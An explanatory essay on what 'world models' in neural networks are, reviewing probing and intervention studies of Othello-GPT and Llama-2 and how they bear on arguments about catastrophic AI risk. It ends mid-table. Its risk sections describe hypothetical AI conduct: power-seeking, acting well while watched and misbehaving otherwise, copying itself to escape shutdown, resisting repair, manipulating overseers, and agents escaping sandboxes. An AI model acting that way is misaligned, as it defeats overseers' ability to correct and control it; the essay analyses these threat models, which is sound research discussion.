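# Why the same world-model findings are cited both for and against catastrophic AI risk

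## What a world model is and where it enters the argument about catastrophe

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of the part of the world it deals with, such as the layout of a room for a cleaning robot or the position on the board for a chess program. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry small working models of their surroundings and test actions on them before acting. In recent years researchers have looked for such models inside neural networks that nobody designed to contain one, including large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They have found something like a game board or a map in some networks, but have looked for a coherent picture in others without finding one.

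Both kinds of result appear in arguments about catastrophic risk, which here means the chance that AI causes mass death or that people permanently lose control of it. The term excludes ordinary accidents, such as a delivery robot running somebody over.

People who agree about the findings can disagree about the risk. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, cites a network trained on moves from the board game Othello as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees that they understand the world. Ng thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, while Hinton considers catastrophe, even extinction, a very real prospect, according to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026).

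The wider debate includes four claims about world models. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists planning with a model of the world among the capabilities that would make an AI system dangerous. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes AI that understands the world but pursues no goals as a safer path. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued in a debate covered by The Decoder that language models pose no existential threat at present because they don't understand physical reality and cannot truly plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a wrong prediction of the future can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

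| Claim | Holder |
| --- | --- |
| Having a world model raises the risk | Carlsmith |
| Having a world model lowers the risk | Bengio |
| Lacking a good world model lowers the risk | LeCun, in The Decoder |
| Lacking a good world model raises the risk | *Towards Safe World Models* |

LeCun holds three of the four. Slides from his April 2026 lecture, available from French Tech Journal (2026), list "controllable and safe" among the properties of agents built around a world model. In the lecture, he said it could be dangerous to let agents act when they cannot predict the results, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). These views are compatible, since a machine that could never threaten humanity can still cause accidents. But no one can state such a position, let alone assess it, without specifying what "world model" means and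 which harm is at issue.

### How researchers look inside a network

Most of the relevant experiments concern sequence predictors, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word, a game move or a turn on a taxi route. The network converts the items so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous ones. The last layer scores every possible next item. During training, a program compares those scores with the item that came next and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings so that the right item would have scored higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody labels the items with what they refer to. Large language models begin as sequence predictors, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions and use tools.

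Researchers can see a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, but these numbers come without labels. To find out whether the activations contain information about a particular fact about the world, researchers train a probe, which is a small function, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the fact from the activations. They fit the probe using many inputs for which they already know the answer, then test it on new ones. The probe has to be small because a large one might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

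Even a small probe can mislead, because a single layer may have thousands of activations, and some weighted sum of them may well track a fact that the network never uses. So researchers also perform interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the network relies on that fact.

A well-known case from 2017 shows both steps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use it as a running example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, and did so as well as the best purpose-built systems of the day. Radford's team then fixed that neuron's value while the network generated text. Human readers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. Later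 work questioned how much the neuron matters to the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues consider those results unclear.

### Three things that people call a world model

Researchers have not agreed on what "world model" means. A computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated video looks, while someone who trains agents by reward may judge it by whether it helps the agent perform. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that papers can therefore report strong progress under one definition yet be impossible to compare under another. Three meanings need separate names in the argument about catastrophe.

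A state representation is activity inside a network from which an observer can read off the current state of the world. Probes look for this. An action model is a component that predicts the state *s′* that will follow if the system takes action *a* in state *s*. This is what LeCun means by a world model, and *Agentic World Modeling* uses it as its core definition. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "state", the internal representation of the current environment, and "dynamics", which govern how the state changes. A system has a coherent world model if its behaviour fits one consistent set of states and rules across all inputs, whatever goes on inside it.

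A robot vacuum cleaner can have a state representation without an action model, and it can have both without a coherent world model. Suppose its network turns camera images into motor commands, and a probe can read the robot's position on the floor plan from the activations. The robot then has a state representation, but it may have no action model, because a network can go straight from "beside the sofa, facing the wall" to "turn left" without computing where a left turn would lead. Adding a simulator that works out the resulting position for each possible movement gives the robot an action model, so it can try out routes before driving them. But the simulator might place the kitchen door differently depending on whether the robot came from the hall or the living room. This incoherence could go unnoticed for weeks, until someone leaves a box in the hall and the robot plans a detour that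 takes it into a wall.

The reverse case is a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program, a variation on an example from Li and colleagues, that looks up the moves so far in a giant table and returns the legal next moves. The table needs 549,946 entries, one for each possible sequence of moves, including unfinished games and the empty board, so it fits easily on a computer. The program never makes a mistake, so its behaviour is perfectly coherent. But the game has only 5,478 different positions, and the table has separate, unrelated entries for sequences that reach the same position. The program contains no board for a simple probe to find and no component that predicts what the board will look like after a move.

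The differences also affect what counts as failure. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* contrasts models for understanding the present with models for predicting the future, and notes that each can fail where the other succeeds. A model may capture everything relevant to a decision and still generate ugly pictures, while a video generator may show realistic futures but be useless for control because it loses track of objects that are out of sight or gets the effects of an action wrong.

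### A testable definition

Li and colleagues wanted to replace arguments about whether networks "understand" with a question that an experiment could settle, so they defined precisely what it means for a network to represent the state of the world. Informally, a network has a world model if a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from some stage of the network's computation.

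In the case of the vacuum cleaner, let *w* be the actual living room with the robot in it. The camera turns *w* into an image, α(*w*). The network's early layers, *f*₁, turn the image into activations, *f*₁(α(*w*)). Let φ(*w*) be the simplified state, here the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function *g*, the probe, such that

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

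In words, reading the position off the activations gives the same answer as going into the room and measuring it. Both *g* and φ must come from classes of simple functions that the researchers fix in advance. Otherwise every network would count as having a world model, since one could pick any *g* and call its output the simplified state. The equation need only hold approximately. A partial match suggests that the world model explains some of the network's behaviour and miscellaneous rules of thumb explain the rest.

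This alone still lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. One is that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could extract the same information directly from the input. If the vacuum cleaner's camera feed had the robot's coordinates stamped in one corner, a probe would find them in the activations, but the network would not have learned a world model. The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because data often contain more structure than they appear to. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies, under mild conditions, that 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct a system with *n* dimensions. A network that predicts such readings may therefore seem to have discovered the whole system when its input already contained that information. One check is to replace the early layers with a random function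 and see whether a probe does just as well.

If researchers train a network to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, they should expect to find favourability represented inside it, because the task requires it. Li and colleagues' definition of an emergent world model excludes such cases, because it requires that no simple function could compute the world model from the network's output.

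The world model must also be causal, meaning that the rest of the network uses it. In the complete version, the world model determines the entire output. They think this is possible for small artificial tasks and unlikely for something like ChatGPT. In the weaker version, it determines one aspect of the output. The neuron from the Amazon reviews fits the weaker version because it controlled the tone of the text but did not determine which letter came next. For general-purpose systems, they speculate that researchers will at most find local world models, which hold for some topics or situations and explain nothing elsewhere.

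Two limits of the definition matter for the risk debate. First, it covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues leave for future work, so a network can meet it without being able to foresee the consequences of anything. Second, accuracy alone does not show that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues deliberately differ here from researchers who assess world models through behaviour, such as Keyon Vafa and colleagues, because the tic-tac-toe table performs perfectly yet contains nothing that deserves to be called a model. The finding that a network "has a world model" in this sense is therefore real but, by Li and colleagues' own account, relatively weak.

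### The argument for catastrophe

The case for worrying about catastrophe is a chain of claims, and a world model appears in only some of them. Carlsmith gives one of the most careful versions in a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The claims are that it will become possible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Making such systems safe would be much harder than making them look safe. Some would seek power in ways nobody intended, people would fail to stop them, and humanity would permanently lose control of its future. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

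The table regroups the parts that concern the AI systems and their surroundings into six premises.

| Premise | Can a world-model finding bear on it? |
| --- | --- |
| Capability: AI beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion | Somewhat |
| Planning: it chooses actions by their predicted results | Yes, above all a finding about an action model |
| Awareness: it grasps what gaining or losing power would do | Yes, if the model covers people, institutions and computers |
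| Conflicting goals: it steers towards outcomes that people do not want | No |
| Affordances: it has access to tools, accounts, money or the internet | No |
| Failed correction: people do not notice or cannot stop it in time | Indirectly, in both directions |

Direct tests settle most questions about capability, but not whether a system that does well on a test will also do well in situations the test left out. Having a world model is some evidence that it will. A taxi driver who knows the map is more likely to find a way around a closed road than one who has memorised routes.

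Action models matter most for planning, which Carlsmith breaks into two parts: using a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and selecting the actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion. An action model supplies the first part. A state representation supplies only a starting point for predictions, and neither supplies the criterion. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game and uses it to choose moves, plans in Carlsmith's sense. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that only writes an excellent business plan on request, since it is not using the plan to bring anything about.

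Both camps tend to overlook that Carlsmith does not require a system to have any particular internal machinery. The system only has to behave enough like a planner that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. Failing to find an action model inside a network therefore does not show that the network cannot plan in this sense. Incoherent behaviour is stronger evidence against the premise, but only for the kind of task on which it appears. Carlsmith is also uneasy about the concept, and lists muddled abstractions of this sort among the most likely ways for the whole argument to go wrong.

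Whether a system meets the premise about awareness depends on what its world model covers. A system that meets it could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and would use that knowledge in making plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, does not meet it because it models only the board. Similarly, a representation of the board inside a network that plays Othello shows that sequence prediction can produce a world model, but not that the network knows anything about power. Language models differ because their training text is full of material about governments, companies and computers, and Carlsmith doubts that training on large amounts of internet text is a good way to keep a system ignorant of its situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023)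 restates this part of the argument in terms of situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. This is separate from knowledge of the wider world, since a system could know a great deal about politics without knowing that somebody is testing it.

Knowledge of this kind becomes dangerous only when a system also has goals. Instrumental convergence, which links the two, is the hypothesis that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and their own continued operation, because those means help with almost any goal. It applies to systems that plan and whose world models are good enough for them to recognize how useful such means would be.

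Carlsmith gives an early, rudimentary example from an OpenAI experiment in which AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. They learned to seize and lock down the movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. He treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. For instance, training might produce systems that never consider grabbing power, even when it would serve them. He describes an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly supplies only one of two towns during storms. Its goals are faulty and people suffer, but it is no threat to humanity as long as it does not hack into extra computers or resist repair. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how training could reliably keep a system in that state once it can tell from its world model that power would help.

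A world model cannot reveal whether a system's goals are faulty. A floor plan is equally useful to a robot that cleans the room and one that blocks the door. This is why Bengio and LeCun can both propose keeping the world model and changing what surrounds it. It also limits how much the findings support the case for catastrophe. When researchers use a probe to read a map out of a network, they learn what the network represents as true, but they would need a separate experiment to learn what it steers towards.

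Affordances lie outside the system. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employer whose contractor cares only about money. The employer pays for the work but withholds the password to the company's bank account. Carlsmith notes that withholding the password does little if the contractor is good at hacking. LeCun also explains recent incidents in terms of affordances. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed-off environments that should have contained the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the agents had a world model in any of the three senses.

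Correcting a misbehaving AI can be easy or close to impossible. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that the laboratory notices trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts down with one that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. World models can make correction easier or harder. If overseers can read a system's world model from its activations, they have a better chance of catching problems early, and the opacity of current networks is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for concern. But a system whose world model includes the overseers and their tests could behave well while they are watching and misbehave otherwise.

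Some of the disagreement about catastrophe would remain even if we knew everything inside these networks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) expects superintelligent machines eventually, and supposes for the sake of argument that they also have the motive. He objects that nobody has convincingly explained how motive and intelligence together would lead to the death of every human. Probing a network cannot settle that, because the answer depends on wars, supply chains and how hard people are to kill.

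## The Othello-playing network and the claim that AI understands

Perhaps the best-known evidence that a sequence predictor can build a world model comes from a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to study a dispute about language models. Some researchers thought that these models only memorise surface statistics, meaning correlations between words, while others suspected that they learn something about what produced the text. This is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a sentence, whereas the full state of a board game is its position.

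In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own. The mover then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so working out who owns each square from a list of moves requires keeping track of the flips.

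### Training on lists of moves

Li and colleagues named the network Othello-GPT. It has the same basic design as the GPT language models but only eight layers. Its vocabulary consists of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can put a disc. The researchers fed it games as lists of moves (E3, D3, C4 and so on) and trained it to predict the next move. They did not tell it the rules, show it a board or indicate which squares are neighbours.

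The researchers trained one copy of the network on 20 million games that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random. They trained another on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games between people, and kept the rest for testing. They then checked whether the move that each copy rated most likely was legal. This move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the copy trained on random games, 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

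The championship copy probably did worse because it saw fewer games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models separately on 20,000 championship games and 20,000 random ones. Every model made fewer illegal predictions when trained on the championship games.

Othello has far too many possible games for a network to store them all, but Li and colleagues tested for memorisation directly. They built a new training set of 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, C5, and with it a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on move sequences it had never seen. Some board positions in those sequences can also arise from other openings, so not every position was new, but the network receives only the moves as input.

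### Finding the board and changing it

To look for a representation of the board inside the network, the researchers trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, with one hidden layer between the activations and the answer, got only 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

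Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, was not impressed at first. She explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that the activations could hold nothing more than a compressed list of moves. A probe with a hidden layer, trained on the right answers, could have learned to turn that list into a board itself. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this objection, since that network's activations also keep some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe could not turn it into a board. However, training might rearrange the list into a form that the probe can convert more easily.

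The intervention gives a better reply. Li and colleagues took the activations *x* at the latest move and nudged them until the probe reported a different board *B′*, in which one disc had the opposite colour. Each nudge follows the rule

*x′* = *x* − α · ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *L* measures how far that reading is from *B′*, and α sets the size of the nudge. They did this at every layer from the fourth to the last. A change at a single layer tends to wash out, because later layers draw on the earlier moves again and restore the original disc.

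If the network uses its internal board to make predictions, they should now match the legal moves on the altered board, *B′*. When *B′* had *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out as errors. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the network's original predictions against the altered boards.

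They then repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average error was 0.06, against 2.59 without the intervention. This is the paper's most convincing result because statistics about move sequences cannot explain how the network picks out the moves that would be legal on boards no sequence leads to.

Kenneth Li retells the experiment as a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an article in The Gradient. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and begins to call out legal moves itself. One friend finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the pieces on the board. The other rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that the crow has formed a model of the game, but declines to say whether it understands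 what it hears.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler representation of the board, based on whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was rather than whether it was black or white. On the same network, linear probes for colour were right about 75% of the time, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time.

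Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn. Let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let *m* be 1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then *t* × *m*. A linear probe can add *t* and *m* in any proportion but cannot multiply them, so it can read *m* but not the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which probably explains why Li's team needed one.

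This result removes most of the doubt about the probes, because a weighted sum is far too simple to reconstruct a game of Othello. It changed Mitchell's mind, and she says that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

The intervention also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as with the original method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02.

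They also found that, from about the middle of a game and increasingly often towards the end, the network has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its whole internal board is first correct. As the game goes on, each square that is still empty is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder cues may be enough. Yet changing discs in the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use the board alongside one or more shortcuts. Under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed, the board is causal but does not determine the entire output.

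Yuan and Søgaard tested whether the findings were limited to one small network. They trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on the same games, and every model had an error rate below 0.1% when trained on the full set of random games. Starting with a model already trained on ordinary text often raised the error rate. With 2,000 random games, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 49.2% of the time when trained from scratch and 74.4% when it had first been trained on text.

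Since probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' activations directly. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found that the board features matched closely, in some cases even when the map was learned without paired examples. Networks with quite different designs had developed similar internal representations. This similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is less direct evidence that the networks represent a board than altering a disc in a network's activations and seeing its predicted moves change.

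### A bag of small rules

Evidence that a network represents the board does not show how it computes the board. A programmer would probably write a short procedure that places each disc in turn and flips the discs it traps. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for such a procedure and mostly found rules that each cover a few squares. One rule in effect marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if somebody has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player. When it is, the network gets those squares right only in later layers, where other rules outweigh the mistake.

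The part of the network that picks legal moves looks similar. The researchers counted 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs that ends in one of the mover's own. Single neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond to how far the game has gone, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early on. Lin and colleagues called their report interim and could not rule out that the network also contains a single succinct algorithm.

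This makes Mitchell doubt what kind of world model the network has. She wants a world model to be causal, relevant to the task, abstract or compressed, and easy for the system to use. She thinks Othello-GPT's board is causal and relevant, but that nobody has shown it is abstract or easy to use. She compares it with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by piling circles on circles. She contrasts both with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that lets people answer many questions at a glance. In February 2025 she concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still missing. She thinks people also use heuristics, but that our limited memory and energy force us to find more general models.

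Commenters under Lin and colleagues' post raised a good objection. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can have 60 moves. It cannot update the board move by move as a program would, because the finished board from an earlier move appears only in the later layers, too late to be used in the calculation for the present move. Running many local checks at once may be close to the best solution the design permits. One commenter compared it to an adding circuit, whose parts each perform a trivial logical operation that doesn't look like addition. If Othello-GPT's rules are mostly the same few rules shifted around the board, they might still count as one algorithm.

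That defence works for the game the network was trained on, but Mitchell also doubts that a collection of rules tied to particular squares could adapt to a 10×10 board. A person who knows the rules of Othello could play on one immediately.

"Bag of heuristics" may also describe only part of the network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the board, at most four questions deep. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons, while the other neurons did not fit such simple rules as closely.

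Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, and looked at moves to squares away from the centre. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore seem to implement the rules attributed to them, but the network usually works without them, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms are involved. They also cite work from 2025 on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not reduce to local rules.

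### From tracking a board to understanding

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter from August 2023, Ng calls Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build world models and do not just parrot words. He has little doubt that models trained on human text build them too. As further evidence, he mentions that a model trained to follow instructions in English can then follow them in other languages. He concludes that language models understand the world to some extent, but he regards the question as philosophy because there is no agreed scientific test for understanding.

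Generalizing from Othello to human text is a big step. An Othello position contains everything needed to list the legal moves, so a network that predicts moves gains a great deal by tracking it. Ordinary text has no such compact state behind it. Li writes in The Gradient that, for real language models, we know at best a small fraction of the underlying world model. How much of the world a particular language model represents has to be established separately for each topic.

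Hinton agrees with Ng that AI understands, but he gives a more general argument in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk. A table of common phrases is enough to guess that "chips" follows "fish and", but to predict the next word as well as possible, a system has to understand what the speaker is saying. For example, it cannot predict the answer to a question well without understanding the question.

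Othello-GPT only partly supports this argument. A system can predict a sequence without representing what the sequence is about. The tic-tac-toe table described earlier predicts perfectly but contains no representation of the board. A table works for tic-tac-toe because the game is so small. Othello is too large for that, and the network learned to track the board, though late in the game it apparently relies on cruder cues when they are sufficient. Training on prediction seems to produce about as much of a world model as is useful for the task. For a system that predicts all human text, that could be a lot, and Hinton may well be right, but the Othello experiments cannot show how much.

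Even a perfect internal model of the board would not necessarily amount to understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a heated dispute over whether such models understand language, or the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. Some positions in that dispute make evidence from inside a network irrelevant. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person can follow the rules to send out convincing replies without understanding a word, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position.

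A common answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that the person does not understand Chinese but the whole system of person, rulebook and paper does. Ng notes that no single neuron in his brain understands machine learning either. Someone who accepts Searle's argument has no reason to change their mind because of Othello-GPT, since the argument applies whatever the rulebook contains. Even if it contained a diagram of the board, the person would still only be following rules. The contents matter a great deal to someone who accepts the systems reply, because a system that looks up every answer in a giant table is a poor candidate for understanding, and the interventions show that Othello-GPT does not work that way.

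Accounts that do leave room for such evidence differ in what they require. Four requirements come up often.

| Requirement for understanding | Does Othello-GPT meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Use: the system relies on what it represents | Yes, since changing a disc changes the predicted moves |
| Generalisation: it copes with cases outside its training | Yes for new games and impossible positions on the usual board; nobody has shown it for other boards |
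| Grounding: its symbols connect to the things they stand for | Partly, since it captures how squares relate but has no contact with boards or discs |
| Compact explanation: a few principles cover many cases | Not shown |

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, build a theory from requirements like these. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels. A system has conceptual understanding if it has one internal feature for a thing's many appearances, such as different descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links such features into facts and keeps those facts up to date. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates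 them.

Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT at the middle level because it updates its representation of the board as the game goes on. The local rules that Lin and colleagues found count against placing it higher, unless those rules turn out to be one algorithm running in parallel. Beckmann and Queloz expect sophisticated and crude mechanisms to coexist within a model, so a bag of heuristics is consistent with their view.

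They also consider an objection about jet streams. An informed classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's calculations, although no variable in the model stands for one. Nobody would say that the model understands jet streams, so why say that Othello-GPT understands the board? They answer first that a simple linear probe can read the board, so the network has organised the information and doesn't merely contain it. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, which reproduces the layout of the board. Third, they cite the interventions.

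The point about layout is the weakest. Li and colleagues saw a jumbled version of the grid even in an untrained network, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that some of the pattern may come from the probing method. The interventions are strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, but they do not answer the jet-stream example on their own, since moving a jet stream inside a climate model would change its forecast too. The first answer is a stronger reply to that example, because Othello-GPT has a separate direction for each state of each square, much as a player would describe the board, and the climate model has nothing comparable for jet streams.

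Some philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. Othello-GPT meets this requirement because its representation of the board can differ from the actual board, as it briefly does when the rule about A4 marks a player's own disc as the opponent's.

Grounding is a harder question. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) cites his answer that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because to do so it would need to know about Churchill, lines and sand. Training shaped the board inside Othello-GPT to fit the game, so the match is not an accident like the ant's, but the network has never had any contact with a board.

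Yuan and Søgaard think their results refute the claim that a system trained on symbols alone cannot connect them to anything. They are right about how the squares relate to one another. But rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, so nothing in randomly played games distinguishes corner A1 from H8. A network can learn the whole layout from such games and still be unable to tell which corner of a real board "A1" names. This hardly matters for Othello, which two people can play without a board by calling out moves. It matters more for words like "flood" or "pain", which is another reason to be cautious about applying findings from this network to language models.

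It is reasonable to say that Othello-GPT understands something about Othello positions, on most accounts of understanding that allow evidence from inside a network. This does not mean that it understands the game, including what makes a move good or why people play. In a Harvard interview, Keyon Vafa warns that when a system talks and writes proofs as people do, we naturally assume that it must have a mental model like ours. Li's team checked an assumption of this kind by looking inside a network, and Vafa and colleagues later tested the same sort of network for coherence from the outside.

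### A state representation without a goal

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict moves, not to win. The version that most later researchers have studied learned from random games, where the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, whether it wins or loses the game. The network therefore represents the state of the board but does not steer the game towards any outcome. AlphaGo, by contrast, was trained to win at Go.

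Li and colleagues changed discs one at a time in each copy's internal board and measured how much each change affected the predicted move. In the copy trained on random games, the discs that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. Many other discs also mattered in the copy trained on championship games, as one would expect of strategic play. Li and colleagues describe this copy as having learned to make strategically good moves.

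That looks more like a goal, but the training rewarded the copy for matching expert players' moves, whether or not those players won. Experts try to win, so a good imitation of them will often look as if it is trying to win. To distinguish imitation from a goal, researchers would have to put the network in positions that experts never reach and see whether it still finds a way to win, because counting illegal moves cannot show the difference.

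Othello-GPT also shows little sign of an action model. A move is legal only if it would flip something, so the network has to check for flips, but it can do that without working out the resulting board. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs have just been flipped, but this concerns the last move, not a possible future one. When Yuan and Søgaard asked their models for two moves in a row, the error rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even after training on the full set of random games. Researchers have found planning in other networks, but the Othello experiments are not evidence of it.

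Ng and Hinton can therefore agree about understanding and still disagree about extinction. In December 2025 Hinton was still worried, telling Zhao (2025) that his mission was now to warn people about AI, especially about the risk that it won't need us once it gets smarter than us. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said in June 2026 that the beings we are creating will soon be much smarter than we are. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%.

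Ng has not changed his view either. In an earlier letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he called claims about extinction sensationalist and worried that they were scaring young people away from the field. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, from March 2026, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He adds that "doomsayers" pushed the argument a couple of years earlier and that the AI community fortunately beat it back.

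Hinton's warning depends on AI becoming more capable than people and on what it would then want or need. A network that tracks 64 squares is almost no evidence about either. Hinton's view that models understand is therefore not a reason to cite Othello-GPT as a step towards catastrophe, and Ng can accept the finding without conceding anything about risk.

Carlsmith's premise about awareness implies that a world model would matter more for risk if it covered people. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, argues that language models already have theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else thinks or feels. He cites tests on which GPT-3 answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%, and he fears that AI could come to understand us better than we understand it. The tests measure behaviour, so they do not show what the models represent internally,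 but they concern the kind of knowledge that a system would need to manipulate its overseers.

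## The map of the world inside Llama-2 and the dispute over what it shows

To look for a world model inside a real language model, researchers need a subject where they already know the right answers. Geography works because every place has a known latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models Meta released that year. Far more capable models have since replaced Llama-2, but people still argue about what such a map shows and what it means for safety.

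### Reading coordinates off the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists: places worldwide, in the United States and in New York City; historical figures from the past 3,000 years; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. They fed each name or headline into the model and recorded the model's activations at the last word or part of a word. They then fitted linear probes to these activations to predict where each place is, or when each person died or each work appeared.

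Let *A* be a table of activations with one row per name, and let *Y* hold the true coordinates or dates. The probe is the set of weights *W* that minimises

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term is the probe's error. The second penalises large weights, which helps keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the data. Gurnee and Tegmark measured accuracy on new names with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table gives *R*² for three sizes of Llama-2, by number of parameters (the adjustable settings inside the network).

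| List | Entries | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
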